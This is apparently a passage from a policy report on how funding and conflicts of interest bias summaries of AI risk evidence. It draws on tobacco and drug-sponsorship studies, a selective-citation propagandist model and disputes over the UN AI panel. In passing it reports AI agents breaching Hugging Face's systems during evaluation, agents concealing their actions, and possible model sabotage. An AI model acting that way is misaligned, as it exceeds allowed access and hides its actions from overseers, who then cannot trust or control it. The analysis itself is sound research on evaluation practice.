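Reviewers can also object to the redactions themselves. METR (2026) published comments on five redactions in an Anthropic report about possible sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model. Readers can learn from such comments whether a missing passage matters. This helps when the passage is unimportant, but if it is important, as with the assessment of research speed, readers still don't know what it contains.

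A second reviewer, chosen by someone else, could read the same confidential evidence and reach a conclusion before seeing the first reviewer's. If both agreed, readers would depend less on one organisation's judgement. Redactions could also expire. A detail that would help a competitor in November 2026 may be of little use to one two years later, but publishing it then would still let people check whether METR had judged well.

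### Tests by government institutes

Government institutes have some advantages over private evaluators. They do not depend on developers for income, and their staff can handle classified material, which is important for weapons research. They also find problems, as when Britain's AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own testing of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, separate from the four the company had disclosed. Anthropic said it planned to assess the records of that incident too.

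Most government testing began by agreement with the companies. When the British and American institutes tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, they described their findings as preliminary because they had limited time and resources. A government may also have its own interest in the result, for example if it wants its national companies to lead the field or has already committed to strict regulation.

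The European Commission has firmer legal powers. Under the AI Act it can evaluate general-purpose models itself and demand documents from the companies that provide them. It must also protect those companies' trade secrets, so, like METR, it could be confident of a conclusion that it cannot fully explain in public.

An assessment body that cites such a conclusion should therefore state who saw the evidence, who chose the reviewer and whether the company redacted anything important. For METR's finding on research speed, it might write: "METR, which Anthropic invited to examine confidential data, concluded that the company was developing its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative." Critics of METR and of Anthropic could both accept this summary, though they would still disagree about how fast Anthropic was moving.

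## How strongly interests bias a summary

Telling readers who paid for a piece of evidence helps them only if they know how much money tends to change a conclusion. Researchers have measured this for tobacco and medicines. An interested party can bias a summary by four routes:

- It can shape which studies exist, by paying for some and not others.
- It can select which studies people cite.
- It can change the wording of a conclusion.
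- It can refuse to accept the result.

The European Environment Agency lists tobacco companies' strategies as funding research that helped their case, suppressing and criticising research that hurt it, changing the standards for research, and taking their own reading of the evidence directly to the press and policymakers.

### Tobacco reviews and drug studies

Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, examined 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Two assessors graded the quality of each review without knowing who had written it or what the researchers hoped to find. Thirty-nine reviews concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and authors with ties to the tobacco industry had written 29 of them.

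Barnes and Bero then adjusted for quality, peer review, topic and year. Industry affiliation was the only factor associated with finding no harm, with an odds ratio of 88.4 (95% confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5). A reader who trusted only the higher-quality or peer-reviewed articles would not have avoided the problem.

The effects in medicine are much smaller. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. A risk ratio of 1.27 means an outcome was 27% more common in the sponsored studies.

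| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

The last row compares each study's results with its conclusions, so it comes closest to measuring the effect of wording alone. Sponsored studies were about a sixth less likely to have conclusions that matched their results.

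Lundh and colleagues found no sign that sponsored studies were worse by the usual standards. Sponsored studies were somewhat better at blinding, which means hiding from participants or researchers who receives which treatment. The bias must therefore come from something the standard checks do not cover. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several possibilities from the review, including how sponsors frame the question and which results they report.

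### Why one figure is 88 and the other 1.3

Much of the difference comes from the choice of measure. Barnes and Bero reported an odds ratio, which compares odds. If 90% of one group and 50% of another reach some conclusion, the odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, so the odds ratio is 9, while the risk ratio, which compares probabilities, is only 1.8.

*Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, a news item in the medical journal BMJ, reported that industry-affiliated authors were "88 times more likely" to find no harm, which is impossible. At most 77 of the 106 reviews had unaffiliated authors, and ten of those found no harm, a rate of at least 13%. Even if every affiliated review had found no harm, their rate would have been at most 7.7 times as high.

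The counts suggest it was close to that limit. If two affiliated reviews had found harm, 29 of 31 affiliated reviews (94%) and 10 of 75 others (13%) would have found none. The risk ratio would then be 7 and the odds ratio 94, near the published 88.4.

Odds ratios exaggerate the effect in drug trials too, though by less. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* compares trials that companies funded alone with trials that they funded jointly with others. The results favoured the company's product in 92% of the trials funded by companies alone and 80% of the jointly funded trials. The odds ratio is 2.9, but the risk ratio is only 1.15.

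A gap between 7 and 1.3 remains, for at least two likely reasons. First, most drugs that reach a large trial have shown some promise, so independent researchers often get favourable results too. If they do so 80% of the time, bias can't push the risk ratio above 1.25. Independent reviewers of passive smoking rarely found it harmless, which left room for a much larger ratio. Second, reviewers have more freedom than people running a trial, because they decide which studies matter, while a trial produces numbers that are hard to explain away.

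We also don't know how much of either figure is cause and effect. A tobacco company could pay a scientist to change his mind, but it was easier to find one who already agreed and pay for his travel. Barnes and Bero counted both as affiliated. The difference hardly matters to a reader of the finished review, but it matters a great deal to anyone choosing a remedy, because a rule against taking money would not change the views of people whom funders picked for their sincere opinions.

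An agreed summary of AI risk is a kind of review, so the tobacco result is the more worrying comparison. But most of the tobacco reviews probably had one or a few authors, and a large panel whose members have different interests should be harder to bias.

### How to mislead with true results

An interested party can bias a summary without paying for any studies. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models a propagandist who passes on real results from honest scientists but leaves out those that hurt his case.

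In the model, option A works half the time. Option B is slightly better, but the scientists and policymakers don't know at first whether it is slightly better or slightly worse. Scientists who favour B test it a fixed number of times per round, share the results with colleagues and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policymakers start out doubtful about B and run no tests. They hear from some of the scientists and from the propagandist, who sees every result but forwards only those that make B look worse than A.

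Although nobody in the simulations faked anything, in many of them the scientists became more than 99% sure of the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite.

If B truly succeeds 60% of the time, chance alone will make some studies look bad, and small studies far more often than large ones. B will succeed in at most half the trials in about 37% of ten-trial studies, compared with about 3% of hundred-trial studies.

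To see when the propagandist wins, suppose an adviser wants to know whether B's success rate is 60% or 40%. Each success multiplies her odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5, so only the surplus of successes over failures matters. If the true rate is 60%, ten-trial studies have an average surplus of 2, but about 17% of them have more failures than successes (another 20% are even and leave her odds unchanged). If the propagandist forwards all of that 17%, he passes on an average of 0.47 more failures than successes for each study the field produces.

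| | Ten-trial studies | Hundred-trial studies |
|---|---|---|
| Successes in at most half the trials | 37% | 3% |
| Average surplus of successes per study | 2 | 20 |
| Average shortfall forwarded, per study in the field | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Share of studies she must read herself to move towards the truth | 24% | 0.4% |

With twenty ten-trial studies, the propagandist pulls her down by 9.4 on average. Reading four of the twenty herself pulls her up by 8, so she still drifts towards the wrong answer. Reading five pulls her up by 10, which is just enough for her to drift towards the right one.

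Like the main version of the model, this calculation counts a study twice if she both reads it and receives it from the propagandist. Without double counting, the share she has to read falls from 24% to 19%. Weatherall and colleagues also found that removing double counting made the propagandist weaker but still effective.

More research can make the bias worse. If the field grows from twenty studies to forty and a reader still looks at only five, a propagandist has twice as many bad results to send her. A long scientific debate can also help him because it gives him more chances to send them.

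A propagandist who runs his own experiments does best by making each study tiny. Suppose he wants to hide that option B is better than the alternative, and he has money for 1,000 trials of B. He could call each trial a study and publish only the 400 or so in which B fails. A single study with all 1,000 trials would almost certainly show that B is better, so he would have nothing to publish.

Well-meaning journalists can do similar damage. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a reporter who gives the policymakers one result for each side every round, and found that this slowed the policymakers' acceptance of the truth. With the ten-trial figures above, one favourable and one unfavourable study together shift the adviser's belief only about a quarter as far as two studies picked at random. A summary that cites one study for each side would have the same effect.

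### How far the model applies

The policymakers in the model update correctly on every result they receive, but they treat the propagandist's selection as a random sample. An adviser who knew that the propagandist forwards every bad result, and that the field had run twenty studies, could use the number of bad results to judge whether B works. She would expect three or four if B succeeds 60% of the time and twelve or thirteen if it succeeds 40% of the time, so receiving only three would be good evidence that B works.

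Judging how strongly interests bias a summary requires knowing the total number of studies. An assessment body should therefore ask a developer for a list of every safety test run on a model, including abandoned tests, before reading the results. It should also set its search terms and inclusion rules before anyone knows which studies will qualify, and give large studies more weight than small ones.

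The model also has only one propagandist, whereas campaigners and companies push in different directions on AI. If two opposed propagandists each forwarded every study that suited them, the adviser would receive all the studies except those that favoured neither side, and she would learn the truth. This supports having opponents on a panel, but the argument fails if one side has more staff to search for studies or if the adviser trusts one side more.

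The model assumes that every study measures the same thing, and of its assumptions this one fits AI worst. Two laboratories that test different AI systems with different prompts may both be right when they disagree, and an unfavourable result may be a real finding about one system instead of chance. The model therefore shows that selective citation can have a very strong effect, but the 24% figure should not be applied to AI.

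### What the AI cases can show

The disputes over the EU code, the UN panel and Anthropic's redactions show who could have influenced a text. None isolates the effect of money on a conclusion, so they provide no AI equivalent of the 1.27 figure for drug studies.

The Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey comes a little closer to measuring this bias. People with ties to effective altruism were overrepresented on its panel, making up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who accepted. Correcting for this hardly changed the results. If people with ties put some risk at 20% on average and everyone else put it at 5%, doubling their share would raise the overall average only from 7.1% to 9.2%, which helps explain why the correction made little difference. The correction concerns only who answered, so it cannot show whether a funder influenced which questions the institute asked.

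Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN panel warns about developers testing their own systems but relies heavily on developers' results for its claims about capabilities. The panel does not explain how it corrects for this. Tucker and colleagues identify this reliance but not the size or direction of any resulting error.

Wording is even harder to assess. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares official definitions of AI. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives". Its 2023 revision dropped "human-defined", and the UN panel's 2026 definition mentions neither objectives nor designers. Salvaggio thinks these omissions hide the responsibility of the people who build the systems.

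Salvaggio does not show that a company asked for the change, though a definition that leaves out the makers of AI would be convenient for them. The drafters may only have wanted a definition broad enough to cover systems whose goals nobody writes down. Salvaggio also acknowledges that the same UN report states that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm in one area.

The United States declined to support either AI assessment, but nobody has shown that this changed the wording of either one. The threat of refusal may have mattered more for the EU code, whose drafters needed companies to sign.

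Someone could repeat Barnes and Bero's study for AI. They would collect review articles on one question, such as loss of control, and have assessors grade the conclusions without seeing the authors' names. They would then compare the grades by funding source. If half of the independent papers concluded that the risk was serious, detecting an effect as large as the one in drug studies would take roughly 200 papers in each group. Detecting an effect as large as the one in tobacco reviews would take about a dozen in each.

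The researchers would have to decide in advance which conclusion each funder prefers. Tobacco companies' preference was obvious, but an AI developer might want to play down a danger to avoid regulation, or exaggerate it to make its product seem powerful. If the researchers made no prediction, a critic could treat either result as proof of bias. They would also have to separate the effect of a grant from the choice of whom to fund, perhaps by following the same people before and after they received funding.

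### The dispute over the UN panel's ties

On 25 September 2026, Ahmed (2026) alleged in an investigation for the British newspaper Byline Times that the UN panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies that it has assessed. The investigation was headlined *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*.

A person has a conflict of interest when their interests could affect their judgement. Acknowledging a conflict does not mean that it changed the panel's findings, and an allegation that it did should be tested against the text.

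Four days earlier, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had released its first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), about the AI agents that breached Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was evaluating them. According to the panel, the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. The panel added that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do.

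This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the panel was protecting OpenAI for its backers. It is compatible, though, with the suspicion that ties to donors who worry about AI risk made the panel too alarmed. The press release contains the sweeping claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", but the brief separates what the incident shows from what might happen later, and it does not predict a severe loss of control. The text alone cannot show which members' interests, if any, affected it.

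The UN's disclosure rules would not have prevented the argument, because nobody has to publish the members' declarations of interest. The General Assembly also did not settle the panel's rules of procedure. By contrast, member governments decide the conflict-of-interest policy at the climate panel and its biodiversity counterpart, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

In July, Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the panel named its donors but gave no amounts or conditions, did not separate money from in-kind help, and published no declarations of interest by individual members. They said these omissions were not evidence of capture.

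Some ties to companies were public from the start and are more direct than a link through a donor. SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN* reported that one nominee, Barral, worked for Google DeepMind and another, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, for a Microsoft research laboratory. When Guterres announced the forty names, he said that all of them would serve "independent of any government, company, or institution", according to a United Nations transcript. Members who serve in a personal capacity do not take instructions from their employers, but their employers still pay them.

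Bengio has an interest too, but of a different kind. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page lists him as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit he founded to develop safer AI. Such an organisation matters more if governments take the dangers seriously. With a public register of interests, readers could see whether an expert receives a salary from a developer or a grant from a foundation that once gave money to one, and judge each accordingly.

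### Safety philanthropy as an interested party

A foundation that exists partly to reduce AI risk has a stake in what a summary says, because its staff have built careers on the view that the risk is large. People who distrust company funding often overlook this and treat charitable funding as neutral.

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the most important example. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that it funds Redwood Research, a non-profit that helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and that the foundation's next $40 billion a year depends on the stock market listings of two AI companies. If so, the foundation has a financial interest in AI companies doing well, even though its mission gives it a reason to stress the dangers of AI.

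Links between AI safety researchers, funders and companies go back years. The campaign group The Citizens (2023) pointed out that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy when it gave OpenAI $30 million.

The foundation is also the main funder of the Forecasting Research Institute, according to The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*. The Review is a student newspaper hostile to these donors, and its larger claim, that they planned a campaign to slow AI down, rests mostly on shared jobs, grants and political donations. Such ties show that people are connected, but they would not prove coordination, even among tobacco scientists, without internal documents like those that came out in the American tobacco lawsuits.

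Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 adversarial collaboration, a study of the foundation's own central concern. It also helped to recruit the concerned side and brief the sceptics, and its co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, wrote the essays that the sceptics read first.

The concerned group's median of 20% depends on who was in the group, and a funder may recommend the people whose arguments it finds most convincing. Those people may share assumptions that other worried experts would reject. The funder's interests could also have influenced the choice of topic, since the project asked about extinction and not, for example, about AI and wages.

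The main finding, that the sceptics hardly changed their views, is less suspect because a foundation that wanted to spread concern would not have hoped for it. The institute published it along with the sceptics' reasons. A finding that goes against the funder's interest deserves more trust than one that suits it, and the same applies to companies. An admission by Anthropic that its own models broke into outside systems is more credible than a claim by the company that they are safe.

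### Disclosure, recusal, exclusion and balance

Disclosure is the simplest remedy, but it is easy to do badly. The BMJ reported that about three-quarters of the passive smoking reviews did not name their funding sources. Disclosure also needs to explain what the funder did. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* covers 192 trials of statins, which lower cholesterol. Of the 95 trials that declared company funding, only 20 explained the company's role.

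Openness about methods does not seem to remove the bias towards sponsors either. Among the most cited company-sponsored trials of 2019 to 2022, results favoured the sponsor in 90% of trials with a public protocol and 84% of those without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only five of the 409 trials had data classed as available to others. Readers can discount a conclusion when interests are disclosed, but they have to guess by how much.

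Recusal means that a member stays out of decisions in which they have an interest. It works well for narrow conflicts. For example, a panel member whose research OpenAI funds could sit out a brief about a breach by OpenAI's agents, and the other 39 members could still write it. Recusal works badly for a general report, because a Google DeepMind employee has an interest in almost every chapter and would have to sit out nearly all of the work.

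Excluding experts with a stake in the findings deals with that problem but also loses their knowledge. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed that the UN panel's expert committee should have no members with direct ties to industry or government. Companies and civil society would each have had a separate advisory council, and, as an option, each working group could have included up to three experts with industry ties. This would have kept Barral and Tadesse off the main committee while still letting the panel ask them how their companies test models.

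The proposal does not cover philanthropic funding. If it also excluded everyone with a grant from a safety foundation, the committee would lose many of the researchers who study loss of control. But if it excluded only company staff, a developer could reasonably complain that the rule removed one interest and left the other.

Nearly everyone who knows the subject has some stake in it, so a body with balanced membership includes people with opposing interests and relies on them to catch each other's omissions. This is the best protection against selective citation, because biased members do less harm when others are biased the opposite way. But somebody has to decide what the sides are and how many seats each gets. Balance also doesn't correct for interests that all the members share. For example, company engineers and safety researchers disagree about a great deal, but both gain if governments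 regard AI as the most important technology of the age.

Combining several safeguards would work better than relying on any one. A panel could publish itemised declarations of interests, keep people with a direct financial stake from drafting passages about their own funder, and recruit reviewers with opposed interests to look for missing studies. The declarations should cover grants from foundations as well as payments from companies.

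The panel could also check whether its conclusions depend on interested sources. Suppose ten studies test whether a safeguard works. Developers ran seven of them and reported success in six, while independent researchers ran three and reported success in one. The summary should give both the overall count, seven successes out of ten, and the count without the developers' studies, one out of three. Bengio's report already marks company sources with an asterisk, so it could give both counts for every key finding. It could then do the same for studies that safety foundations paid for. If no studies remain after the interested sources are removed, the summary should say so.
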